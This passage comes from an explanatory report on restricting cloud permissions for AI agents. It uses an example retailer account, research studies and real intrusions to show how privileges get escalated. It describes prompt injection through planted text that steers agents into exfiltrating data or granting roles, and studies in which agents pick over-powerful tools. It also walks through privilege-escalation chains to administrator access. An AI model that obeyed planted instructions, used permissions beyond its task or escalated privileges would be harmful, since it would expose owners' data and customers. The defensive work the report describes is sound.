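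| Replace the function's code | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Start a virtual machine | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Permissions left | 40 | 28 | 14 | 4 |

The table assumes that no resource policy names the agent's session directly. The boundary blocks the most dangerous requests, but only the session policy stops the agent from searching the rest of the bucket on the night when the orders folder is empty.

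Without a network condition, someone who copies the temporary credential can use it from an outside network. AWS returns the same results as in the last column, so the thief can read the orders folder until the credential expires. The retailer could add a denial for any request from outside its private network, and AWS would then refuse all six requests. The denial needs an exception for calls that AWS services make on the agent's behalf. When the agent fetches an encrypted file, the storage service calls the encryption service, and that call lacks some of the network details, so without the exception the retailer's own agent couldn't read the file.

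The long-term key that the developer pasted into a public repository belongs to the old service account, which still has its 40 permissions if nobody has removed them. The boundary applies to the new role and the session policy to the nightly credential, so neither limits the old key. Only the organisation ceiling does, and it leaves 28 permissions usable from anywhere in the world. The network denial would also cover the old key if the retailer put it in the organisation ceiling, but not if it put it in the new role's policy. Revoking the key and deleting the old service account would be better than either option.

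### A permitted action may not serve the task

The check establishes whether a principal may perform an action, but not whether the action serves the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, stresses this difference. When an agent calls a tool while doing a task for someone, a valid credential doesn't show that the person delegated authority for that call. Suppose a shop assistant who may not see customer records asks the reporting agent for a list of customers. AWS checks only the agent's permissions. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

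Surapani and colleagues want each decision to allow a tool call to also consider who delegated the task, how far that authority extends, and what content prompted the call. AWS already decides whether to allow each request, but without that information. An account owner could add such a check between its own agents and their tools, but it wouldn't help against a stray agent or an intruder's agent that uses a key to call AWS directly.

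The review also lists limits on aggregation among the main unsolved problems. AWS evaluates each request separately, so an agent that may fetch one order file may fetch 50,000. The policies above set no limit on the total.

An agent with only the 4 remaining permissions could still do harm. A customer could use an order's delivery notes to tell the agent to copy other customers' addresses into the note it writes when a run finishes. If the agent obeyed, AWS would allow every request, because the agent would be fetching files from the correct folder and writing to the correct place.

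## How are an agent's permissions cut to what its task needs, and does it work?

The retailer could restrict its reporting agent to 4 actions only because it knew which 4 the agent needed. An owner who doesn't know can check the logs and remove any permissions the agent hasn't used. The owner can also keep the agent's permanent role small and grant it more access temporarily, or work out a set of permissions for each task before the agent starts. All of these methods reduce what can be done with a stolen or misused credential. There is less evidence on how often they also stop an agent from doing its job, and the most detailed figures come from a test on 100 invented tasks.

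### How much excess there is

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a Microsoft finding that identities across several cloud platforms used only 1% of the permissions they held. The figure is from Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud permission risks, which Joy Chik presented that March in a blog post about new Microsoft identity products. Microsoft has an interest in a dramatic number because it sells such products. The figure also doesn't measure danger, since it counts a harmless unused permission the same as one that can delete everything.

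The other figure comes from research presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022. Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. A workflow is a series of automated steps, such as building and testing a program after somebody changes its code. The 99.8% is the share of workflows with excess permissions, not the size of the excess, so it can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 1%. Neither figure is about AI agents, and both are more than three years old.

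For agents, Parkinson and colleagues give an example rather than a rate. A coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can open, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. In 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs reported that an instruction planted in a public repository could steer an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this.

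In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes how excess permissions build up. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. Later somebody wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and the team grants a wider role instead of rethinking the original one. Or a team grants an administrator role to get a trial working and never narrows it. Microsoft gives no figures for how often this happens.

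### Removing what the logs show to be unused

On AWS, a tool called IAM Access Analyzer compares the permissions in each role's policies with the activity in CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, and lists those that the role hasn't used. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* sets out a routine for agents:

1. The owner turns on the analyser for the whole organisation, so that it covers every agent's role.
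2. Staff go through the findings every week, starting with the most severe, and turn them into requests for changes.
3. A separate service, AWS Config, detects changes to agents' policies and alerts the security team without waiting for the next review.
4. At longer intervals, people hold a formal review and sign off the result. They review an agent that can change production data more often than one that only looks things up.

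AWS asks for human review because the analyser can't determine whether an agent will need an unused permission for upcoming work, or whether somebody expected a recent policy change. It also warns that automation alone produces findings nobody acts on.

Azure and Google Cloud have comparable tools. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of serverless applications (programs that a cloud platform runs on demand), names Azure Monitor and Google's Security Command Center. It notes that both, like the AWS tool, report excess permissions only after the owner has deployed the program.

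The result depends on how far back the owner looks, and the AWS guidance doesn't set a period. Suppose the reporting agent also had to restore archived orders each January for an annual report. In October, the permission to restore files would look unused in the last 90 days of logs. If the retailer removed it, the report would fail three months later, perhaps after everyone had forgotten the change. A full year of logs would reveal the need, but a new agent would keep its surplus permissions for a year while those logs accumulated. A reviewer who knows about the January report can keep the permission, or remove it and grant it for one day each year.

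Logs can also overstate what an agent needs, because they include actions its task didn't require. On the night the orders folder was empty, the agent read customer records from the rest of the bucket. Anyone who judged by past use alone would conclude that it needs access to all of them. An intruder who tests a stolen key can also make surplus permissions look necessary. The logs show which files an agent reads only if the owner has turned on logging for data reads.

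Logs also don't cover any part of a program that hasn't run yet. The tool in *Permissions on the Loose* analyses source code instead, so it can measure excess permissions before anyone deploys the program. This could help with the retailer's scheduled function but not with the reporting agent, because the model chooses that agent's steps as it runs.

Removing unused permissions works best for an agent that repeats one job. If an agent does 30 different jobs while the owner is watching, its role keeps every permission any of those jobs used, and the agent holds all of those permissions during each job.

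### Lending access for a limited time

An agent with varied jobs can keep a small permanent role and borrow others. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity the same and putting the time limit on the extra role, token or approval. For the January report, the launcher program would ask for a role that can restore archived files, stating the task and how long it will take. The platform can grant a low-risk role automatically, but Microsoft wants an additional approval for deleting or exporting data or changing permissions. The extra role expires when the work is done.

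Parkinson and colleagues describe existing products that grant a time-limited role automatically, after approval, or not at all, depending on how sensitive the role is. The role also has to expire automatically, since Microsoft warns that temporary access otherwise becomes permanent in practice. Even then, access can slightly outlast the deadline, because revoking a role takes time to spread through the platform and requests already under way still finish.

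Approval is a weaker safeguard if people approve nearly everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite a March 2026 post in which Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent had approved 93% of permission prompts. The prompts therefore seldom stopped the agent. Many of the requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't show how often users approved something they shouldn't have.

Anthropic has also built a classifier that approves or blocks some actions in the user's place. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 hand-picked overeager actions. The set is too small and selective to give a general error rate, but the misses show that an automatic approver can't be the only barrier.

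Temporary access also adds a risk if an agent's everyday key can request a stronger role. Anyone who steals that key can make the same request and get whatever the platform grants automatically. In the example account, it is safer for the launcher to make the requests and for the agent never to hold the launcher's credential.

### A budget for borrowed permissions

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more elaborate form of temporary access called elastic least privilege. Each agent has a small baseline of permissions, and its owner sets an outer limit. The agent can temporarily gain more permissions up to that limit, but doing so uses up part of a budget that refills over time. A separate program issues the credentials and withdraws all the extra permissions when the budget runs out, whether or not the agent cooperates.

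The price of the access an agent is borrowing is:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the power of one borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h starts at 1 and is higher for an agent that has made many recent requests. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination that the session already has. With one of the three elements, s is 1.5, and with two, it is 3. The issuing program always refuses the third.

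In the proposal's simulated attack, an agent summarising public issues reads a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent then requests access to one private repository a minute. Access to the first uses 3 × 1.16 × 1, or about 3.5, units of its budget a minute. By the eighth, the total has reached 49.3 units a minute, and too little budget remains to add a ninth. The budget soon runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight. When it tries to publish, the issuing program denies the request because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

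The budget alone would not have kept the code secret, because the agent had access to the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is long enough to copy a lot of code. Only the ban on the combination kept the code from getting out. The scheme also assumes that every route the agent could use passes through the issuing program. A tool with its own stored credentials would break that assumption. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and say that the simulation isn't an empirical result.

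### Working out permissions for each task

An agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program can read it and decide what the agent will need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that does this before the agent starts. It grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The permission is within a fixed ceiling for the department.
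- A classifier, which is a small language model trained for this purpose, predicts from the task description that the task requires it.
- It doesn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and sending web requests. Departments whose work requires a combination are exempt from the rule against it.

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 task descriptions and tested it on another 100. A language model generated all 600 for an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. Each description had a label listing the permissions the task needed. Each permission had a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, and the weights added up to 31.

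| Checks in use | Risk points removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department ceiling | 27.9% | 2 of 100 |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21 of 100 |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |
| Ceiling, classifier and forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |

The classifier produced nearly all of the reduction, but the percentages overstate its benefit. They are measured against a company that gives every agent all 15 permissions, and they count needed permissions that the system wrongly removed as well as surplus ones, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The ceiling added 0.2 points to the classifier's score only because it blocked two permissions that tasks needed. A fairer comparison is with a company that already uses department ceilings, where the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining points.

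In Noyan's main comparison, which used slightly looser settings than the table, the classifier granted at least one unneeded permission on 23% of tasks and withheld a needed one on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model given six examples, withheld needed permissions on only 11% of tasks but granted unneeded ones on 42%. With 100 test tasks, a rate of about 20% could easily be off by eight points in either direction.

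Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. The system should wrongly refuse something on fewer than 10% of tasks, and on average at least 90% of the grants of each permission should be correct. Neither model met both conditions at any setting tested.

At the settings used in the table, a quarter of the surplus grants were for reading databases. One permission covered every database, so the classifier could not allow access to a harmless one without also exposing the customer records. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier. Cloud policies can already make some of these distinctions, for example by limiting access to a single folder.

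The rules on forbidden combinations of permissions changed nothing in the table because the classifier never granted such a combination. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks used both permissions in a forbidden combination. The rules blocked the other 56 because the department's ceiling contained both.

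Every task in the test was legitimate, so the 84.4% doesn't measure the share of attacks prevented. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much access if an attacker has tampered with the task description. The test also didn't include a running agent or a department missing from the training data. Permissions don't change during a task, so an agent that discovers partway through that it needs other access has to stop or ask.

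*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that, on a benchmark called AuthBench, leading models asked to set permissions before a task withheld access the task needed and also granted access it didn't need.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a stricter design that authorises only the operations implied by the task's wording. If the task refers to something indirectly, the agent should look up what is meant before submitting the task. Otherwise the servers are supposed to block the call.

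### What agents do with access they don't need

A permission the task doesn't need does less harm if the agent doesn't use it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents leave such permissions unused. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three tools used ordinary permissions. The other three had more power than the task required, for example because they skipped a safety check or changed many records at once. The ordinary tools failed at first with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the agent had five turns. The researchers counted a scenario against the agent if it used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

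Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce how often it chose more powerful options than a task needed. This training cut one Qwen model's harm score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-powerful choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically for least privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate of over-powerful choices to 27.0%.

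One idea behind elastic least privilege is that an agent will choose less powerful tools if it can see how much power each one has. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by adding a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and running the same scenarios on eight models. The labels reduced early use of powerful tools in every model that often used them early, by up to 19.3 percentage points.

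But most of these models only postponed using a powerful tool. They tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and then picked a powerful one. The original measure doesn't count this, although a second try with an ordinary tool would have succeeded. The difference can be large. Without labels, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%. The benchmark's headline rates therefore understate how often agents use powerful tools they don't need.

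Labels worked better alongside an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a more powerful one. With both, the large model Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. It still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can supplement enforced limits but can't replace them.

Both studies used simulated tools and deliberately introduced the errors. Without errors, the two Qwen3 models in the second study used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. Results also vary between set-ups. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the later one. Newer models may not do better. *FORTIS* (2026) covers ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that *FORTIS*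 found substantial over-privilege.

An owner therefore can't assume that an agent will leave unneeded permissions unused, especially when something goes wrong. Even if the agent always used its permissions well, someone who stole its key could misuse them.

### When narrow permissions break useful work

One objection is that permissions cut too narrowly stop the agent from working, and that staff under pressure then grant far more than the task needs. Microsoft describes an example in which an administrator role stays in place after the trial ends. At the rate in Noyan's test, a company that gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day would have about 230 of them fail or wait for extra access, which few teams would tolerate for long.

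The objection is much weaker for an agent with one fixed job. The retailer's reporting agent needs the same 4 actions every night, so once the retailer has identified them, the list will rarely be wrong. Automatic narrowing helps because nobody has to guess the right permissions in advance. The agent can start with a broad role in a test account that contains invented data, and the owner can cut the role down to the actions recorded in the logs before the agent gets access to real customer data.

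When an agent with varied jobs lacks a permission it needs, a temporary grant can mean a short delay instead of a failed task. This only helps if the grant is quick and the access expires. Otherwise, staff still have the same reason to give the agent a broad permanent role. Someone must also be available to approve sensitive requests, which is difficult when the agent runs at night.

Owners can find out how much work a restriction would break before they enforce it. The system Noyan describes can run in an observe-only mode that records what it would have refused and lets the task continue. The owner can then count the legitimate actions the restriction would have blocked, as well as any misuse.

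Counting only one of these measures can be badly misleading. When Parkinson and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B the labels, its use of powerful tools fell from 12.9% to 3.9% of scenarios, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 82.0% to 45.2%, and the number of scenarios in which it called a tool that didn't exist rose from 96 to 296. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without labels or an instruction it completed only 19.9% of tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That may be the right behaviour for an owner who cares most about safety, but it leaves the task unfinished.

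There are no comparable measurements of how much real misuse narrower permissions prevent. Microsoft, AWS, and government bodies in Singapore and China recommend least privilege for agents, but their recommendations aren't evidence that it works. The best evidence is still the contrast at Hugging Face between two agents whose stolen credentials carried different permissions.

### From 40 permissions to one folder for one hour

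The retailer first turns on logging of data reads for its bucket. After 90 days, the logs show that the reporting agent has used 4 of its 40 permissions. A reviewer asks the developer about the other 36, confirms that they are left over from the week of testing, and removes them. The retailer then limits the listing and fetching permissions to the orders folder. Finally, it revokes the agent's long-term key, and the launcher instead obtains a one-hour credential each night.

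| Stage | What a thief can do with the credential | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| 40 permissions, long-term key | Read or delete any file in the bucket; read the database password and the payment provider's key; replace the function's code | Until somebody revokes it |
| 4 permissions, long-term key | Read every order and customer record in the bucket; write false notes about finished runs | Until somebody revokes it |
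| 4 permissions, one folder, temporary credential | Read the files in the orders folder; write false notes about finished runs | One hour at most |

Cutting an agent's permissions from 40 to 4 removes 90% of them, including the most destructive ones. But someone who steals the agent's credential can still read every customer record, which may be what they wanted. Restricting the agent to one folder protects those records without changing the number of permissions. A count such as Microsoft's 1% is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a credential can do.

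The one-hour limit helps most when someone finds a credential long after it leaked. A stray agent that found the retailer's temporary credential in a public repository the next day couldn't use it. The limit is much less useful against a thief who acts at once, because copying 50,000 order files at 20 files a second takes only about 42 minutes.

Cutting permissions also doesn't undo an earlier theft. If an intruder has already used the old key to read the database password, the retailer has to change the password too.

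The launcher is now a more valuable target than the agent, because whoever controls it can obtain a new credential each time the old one expires. They could also leave out the session policy that the launcher normally passes. The retailer should therefore write the folder restriction into the role, so that anyone who assumes it can access the orders folder and nothing else in the bucket.

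## Why can a modest permission still lead to administrator control?

Taking over the retailer's launcher to read the orders folder would be privilege escalation, which means using the permissions one has to gain permissions that nobody granted. It often takes several steps, each of which may rely on a permission that looks harmless.

### Permissions as a graph

One way to find these chains is to draw the account as a graph. Each principal is a node, and an edge runs from one principal to another if the first can act as, change or instruct the second. A principal's real power includes everything it can reach by following the edges:

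effective permissions of A = permissions of A ∪ permissions of every principal reachable from A

Many ordinary permissions let one principal use another's permissions. Someone allowed to take on a role, or to create a key for another user, can act as that role or user. Someone allowed to replace a program's code can decide what the program does with its role. As Unit 42's *Cloud Cybersecurity Research* explains, a user with AWS's permission to pass roles can create a virtual machine and attach a role to it, and the machine can then use that role's permissions. If the policy doesn't limit which roles the user may pass, this one permission can lead to many others.

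The example account contains a short path to administrator control:

| From | To | What creates the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who finds the public key | Reporting agent | The key still works |
| Reporting agent | Scheduled function | The agent may replace the function's code |
| Scheduled function | A new administrator | The function's role may create principals and change permissions |

A reviewer who checked these permissions one at a time might approve them all, because developers need to update functions and this function may need its role to set up accounts for new staff. But whoever holds the agent's key can replace the function's code, and the new code will run with that role. The platform runs the function on schedule, so an intruder doesn't need permission to start it.

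AWS would evaluate both requests correctly. The agent's policy allows it to replace the function's code, and the function's policy allows it to create an administrator. AWS checks the second request against the function's permissions, so a permissions boundary that stops the agent from creating users doesn't block it. The boundary described earlier does prevent the escalation, but only because it stops the agent from changing the function.

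The old key has no such boundary, and the organisation ceiling doesn't remove its permissions for functions, so a stranger who finds it could still become an administrator. That would be true even if the retailer removed all of the original 40 permissions except the one for replacing code.

The retailer can block this path by taking that permission away from the agent or by narrowing the function's role. Narrowing the role gives broader protection, because it also limits what any developer, program or person with a stolen key can do by changing the function.

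### Administrator rights in eight minutes

An intruder took almost the same path through a real AWS account on 28 November 2025. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, written for the cloud security company Sysdig, Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstruct the attack mainly from the account's audit log.

The intruder found a working key in public buckets that held reference data for the victim's AI models. The key belonged to a user that the victim had probably created to automate work on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. This user could change functions, had limited rights on Bedrock, and could read settings across much of the account, but it was not an administrator.

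The attack then went as follows:

1. In the first six minutes, the intruder listed the account's resources and roles. Attempts to take on two roles named for administrators failed, but the intruder took on three others.
2. By the eighth minute, the intruder had begun replacing the code of a function that ran with an administrator's role. The first version targeted a user whose name suggested administrator rights but who had none. A later version made the function create a new key for a real administrator.
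3. By the eleventh minute, the intruder had used that key to create another user with full administrator rights.

The intruder then collected secrets, logs, code and files, ran the victim's AI models, and started a machine that cost $32.77 an hour. The access ended after an hour and 51 minutes.

Brucato and Clark count 19 principals in the attack, made up of five users and 14 sessions of six roles. The intruder therefore used 11 distinct identities. Four of the users already existed, and the intruder took them over by making new keys for them, so revoking the first key would not have ended the attack.

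The read-only permissions also mattered because they let the intruder find a function worth changing. After becoming an administrator, the intruder also listed the findings of IAM Access Analyzer, the AWS tool that identifies unused permissions. Depending on its setup, the tool can also report which principals have a path to a given resource. An intruder can choose the next step using the same findings that defenders use to decide what to remove.

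Brucato and Clark blame the function's broad role for the escalation. They advise owners to give permission to replace code only to principals that deploy it, and only for named functions. They also warn that someone who can both change a function's settings and pass roles can give the function a more powerful role. Neither permission is enough alone, so a reviewer has to look for the two together.

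### Did a language model take part?

Brucato and Clark believe the intruder used language models throughout the attack, including to make decisions. The best evidence is a setup script that tries to download code from a nonexistent repository under Anthropic's name. Language models often invent plausible names like this. The intruder also tried to enter accounts outside the victim's organisation, including two whose account numbers had digits in ascending or descending order. One session was named "claude-session", and the function's code had comments in Serbian and unusually thorough error handling for something written in minutes.

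Most of these signs could have other explanations. People use sequential digits as placeholders in sample code, and an intruder can give a session any name. Someone could also have written most of the function's code in advance, although the victim's user names had to be added during the attack. Together, the signs make it likely that a model wrote some of the code. They are weaker evidence that an AI agent chose the steps, since Sysdig presents no prompts or transcripts. Sysdig also sells products that detect this kind of attack.

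A person or an ordinary script could have followed the path to administrator control without an AI model. Brucato and Clark call it known and documented.

### A path that began outside the cloud account

In another case, the intruder UNC6426 went from a developer's stolen token to full AWS administrator rights in less than 72 hours. *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises Google's account of the attack. In August 2025, attackers had planted malicious code in nx, a software package for developers. When the code reached an employee's computer, it used an AI tool already installed there to search for sensitive information, and it stole the employee's GitHub token.

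UNC6426 used the token to obtain the credentials of a GitHub service account. That account could request temporary AWS credentials for a role that deploys software, and the deployment role could create other roles. UNC6426 used the deployment role to create a role with full administrator rights, then copied files, shut down production machines and databases, and made the company's internal code public.

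A graph of the AWS account alone would have started at the deployment role and left out the employee's computer and the GitHub service account. Temporary credentials didn't stop the intruder, who needed the deployment role only long enough to create a more powerful one. Google called the deployment role overly permissive. AI is known to have been involved in the search of the employee's computer, but the summary doesn't attribute the later steps to a model.

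### Roles that the platform supplied

Some edges come from roles the customer didn't design. In 2025 Yakir Kadkoda and Ofek Itach, researchers at the security company Aqua, found that several AWS services created or recommended roles with far more access than they needed. The Hacker News' *AWS Default IAM Roles Found to Enable Lateral Movement and Cross-Service Exploitation* (2025) lists SageMaker, which customers use to build and run AI models, and the data services Glue and EMR. The default roles for all three could read and write every storage bucket in the account. Ray, an open-source framework, also created a role with full access to storage.

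Access to storage can lead to administrator control because other AWS services keep their scripts and deployment templates in buckets. A principal that can change those files can change what the services do. Kadkoda and Itach describe a hypothetical attack in which a customer imports a malicious AI model into SageMaker. Code hidden in the model uses SageMaker's role to tamper with a Glue job and steal the job's credentials. The attacker then looks for the bucket that holds deployment templates and alters a template to gain more permissions.

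AWS replied that SageMaker, Glue and EMR were "operating as expected", but said it had resolved the issue by changing the default roles' policies. Owners who set up these services before the change should still check the policies on their existing roles.

AWS also creates a default role in each new account that a company creates within its organisation. According to Brucato and Clark, authorised users in the management account can use this role to gain administrator access to the new account. An agent in the management account with permission to use these roles could therefore become an administrator in many accounts. Service control policies would limit that agent only when it acted through a role in another account.

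In the Sysdig case, the intruder started from an ordinary member account and tried to use this default role across the victim's organisation. The attempt on the management account failed because the role doesn't exist there.

### Trust between accounts

A company can also give another company's account access to its own. Customers of Qubole, a data-processing platform, had created roles in their own AWS accounts that Qubole's account could take on. From 14 to 26 October 2026, an intruder with credentials from Qubole's account used those roles to enter the customers' accounts. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), published by the cloud security company Wiz, describes the investigation.

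Most of the roles were no longer in use. In most of the accounts Wiz observed, the intruder made the only requests from Qubole's account that month. Sentra, the data security company that discovered the attack, had already flagged one role as unused but still able to reach sensitive data. Sentra's *Inside the Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the roles had been dormant since the spring and could read nearly all the data the intruder wanted.

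AWS recommends that customers require a supplier to present a code, called the External ID, when it takes on a role. Morrow and colleagues found that the intruder presented a code with every request and that every request succeeded. The code can't protect a customer from someone who has both the code and the supplier's credentials.

According to Sentra, the intruder read about 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes but made no changes in the customers' accounts. Morrow and colleagues report that the intruder then tested credentials for AWS, Microsoft's Entra ID and Okta, an identity service. Each credential that worked let the intruder act as another principal. A read-only role that can read secrets may therefore lead to one that can make changes. Neither Sentra nor Morrow and colleagues report that the intruder gained administrator control this way.

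Arghire (2026) reports more than a dozen victims in *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack*. Sentra also gives that figure, but elsewhere says dozens. It isn't publicly known how the intruder obtained Qubole's credentials. According to andreyex.ru's *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред*, a Russian version of a BleepingComputer article, AWS said that its own services were unaffected and that the intruder had used roles customers had configured.

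No AI agent is known to have been involved. The intruder took on each role in about a second, which an ordinary script can do. The tool that tested the stolen credentials, TruffleHog, doesn't require a language model either.

The simplest defence would have been to delete the roles when the customers stopped using Qubole. For a supplier still in use, the customer can limit the role to the data the supplier needs and accept requests only from the supplier's network. Sentra says none of the activity came from Qubole's network, so the network restriction would probably have blocked these requests, though it wouldn't block an intruder inside the supplier's systems. The customer's organisation ceiling still applies when the supplier uses the role, because the role belongs to the customer's account.

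### The case for least autonomy

One agent can influence another through what it writes, which can create routes to access that don't appear in any permission policy. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege is insufficient for this reason. An agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve someone else's access. It may also pass work to an agent with different permissions, so that the two together can do something neither could do alone.

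Suppose the retailer adds a second agent to approve requests for temporary access, and it reads the reporting agent's notes before deciding. None of the reporting agent's 4 permissions lets it change access, but one lets it write notes. If the reporting agent copied an instruction planted in an order's delivery notes into its own note, the approving agent could follow that instruction and grant a powerful role.

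Parisel proposes a rule called least autonomy, which limits what agents can do through one another as well as what each can do directly. The method starts by finding pairs of agents that meet, meaning that one can write something the other can read or that they can send each other messages. Parisel treats a message channel as two-way because a reply can also carry a planted instruction.

The next step measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure:

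distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counted from 0 at the top of the company. F runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for sensitive resources. With F at 1.75, two resources whose only common unit is the whole company are 0.875 apart, while two in the same small team, three levels down, are about 0.014 apart.

When one agent writes something another reads, the first agent's influence on the second is the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For a message channel, the calculation covers all the actions of both agents. If the influence reaches a threshold chosen by the company, the graph includes an edge between the two agents. An agent's effective autonomy then consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach, just as the earlier formula combined effective permissions.

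A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance.
- The company has explicitly allowed every edge.
- The graph contains no forbidden combination, such as an agent that can influence the one that approves its access, or a path that links areas the company wants to keep apart.

In Parisel's invented example, one agent submits evidence for a release and another approves it. The first agent's influence on the second is 0.219, which just reaches the threshold. Each agent is well below the individual limit of 0.5, so reviewing either one alone would reveal no problem. The graph still flags the pair because the first agent can influence its own approver.

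### How far path analysis and ceilings answer the argument

Parisel writes that least privilege "remains necessary". Removing the reporting agent's permission to change the function closes a path to administrator control, whatever other agents do. The general problem was already known in 1976, when Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, whom Parisel cites, showed how hard it is to determine whether a principal can eventually acquire a given right, unless the system's rules are restricted.

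Path analysis can include agents if the owner adds edges for influence. Computing the graph is easy at moderate scale. For 50 agents with 40 actions each, a program would compare at most about 3.9 million pairs of actions. Getting the inputs right is harder, because somebody has to record which agents read which notes, which approvals open which resources, and which parts of the company should stay separate. A forgotten supplier role or a key in a bucket won't appear in the graph unless somebody lists it. The owner also has to repeat the analysis whenever permissions or workflows change.

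A path in the graph may not be usable in practice. Parisel acknowledges that the model leaves out timing, conditional approvals and the order of actions, so it can overstate or understate the risk. Its distance measure also treats reading a file and deleting it as equally serious. The threshold can also miss a dangerous pair. If the retailer's two agents worked only with resources in the same small team, their influence could be too small to create an edge. Parisel illustrates the method only with an invented company, so there is no evidence yet of how many real attack paths it would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

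Permission ceilings can block a path to administrator control even if nobody has mapped it. The retailer could use its organisation ceiling to stop every principal except one deployment role from creating administrators. The scheduled function could then not create one, even if an intruder changed its code. But the deployment role would become the obvious target, and UNC6426 reached administrator control through a role like this. The retailer would have to restrict who can use the role and what it can create.

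Ceilings also don't prevent misuse of permitted actions. The retailer can limit the approving agent to granting a few low-risk roles, and AWS will refuse anything else. If a planted instruction causes the agent to grant one of those roles to the wrong principal, AWS will allow it.

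## Which administrator actions do audit logs record, and which deserve an alarm?

If an approving agent gave a role to the wrong principal, the grant would appear in the audit log, so the owner could find and undo it. Other actions leave a record only if the owner has set up logging for them, and some records disappear within weeks.

### What each platform records, and for how long

CloudTrail is active from the day an AWS account opens. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes its Event history, a free, unalterable record of the last 90 days of management events. Each Region (a geographic group of data centres) has its own history, so a retailer that checks only the Region it normally uses would miss a machine that an intruder started in another.

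To keep events longer, a customer creates a trail, which copies them to a bucket. AWS charges nothing for the first copy of management events. Event history never contains data events, so the customer has to add those to a trail. Trails can also include Insights events, which CloudKeeper, a cloud services company, describes as flags for unusual numbers of requests or errors.

Azure divides its records among several logs. The activity log covers changes to resources and a few other sensitive requests, such as fetching the keys to a storage account. It leaves out ordinary requests to view settings, which AWS records. Entra, the identity directory, keeps its own logs of sign-ins and of changes to users, applications and roles. File reads, which Datadog Security Labs lists as GetBlob, go into a separate storage log. Customers have to turn on both that log and the one for Key Vault, Azure's store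 of secrets. Microsoft advises customers to keep Key Vault logs for a year, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns hackers are exploiting password resets*.

| Platform | On by default | Customer must turn on | Standard retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Management events, including requests to view settings | Data events, such as file reads | 90 days |
| Azure and Entra | Changes to resources; sign-ins; directory changes | Reads of files and secrets | 90 days for the activity log; 7 or 30 days for Entra, depending on the licence |
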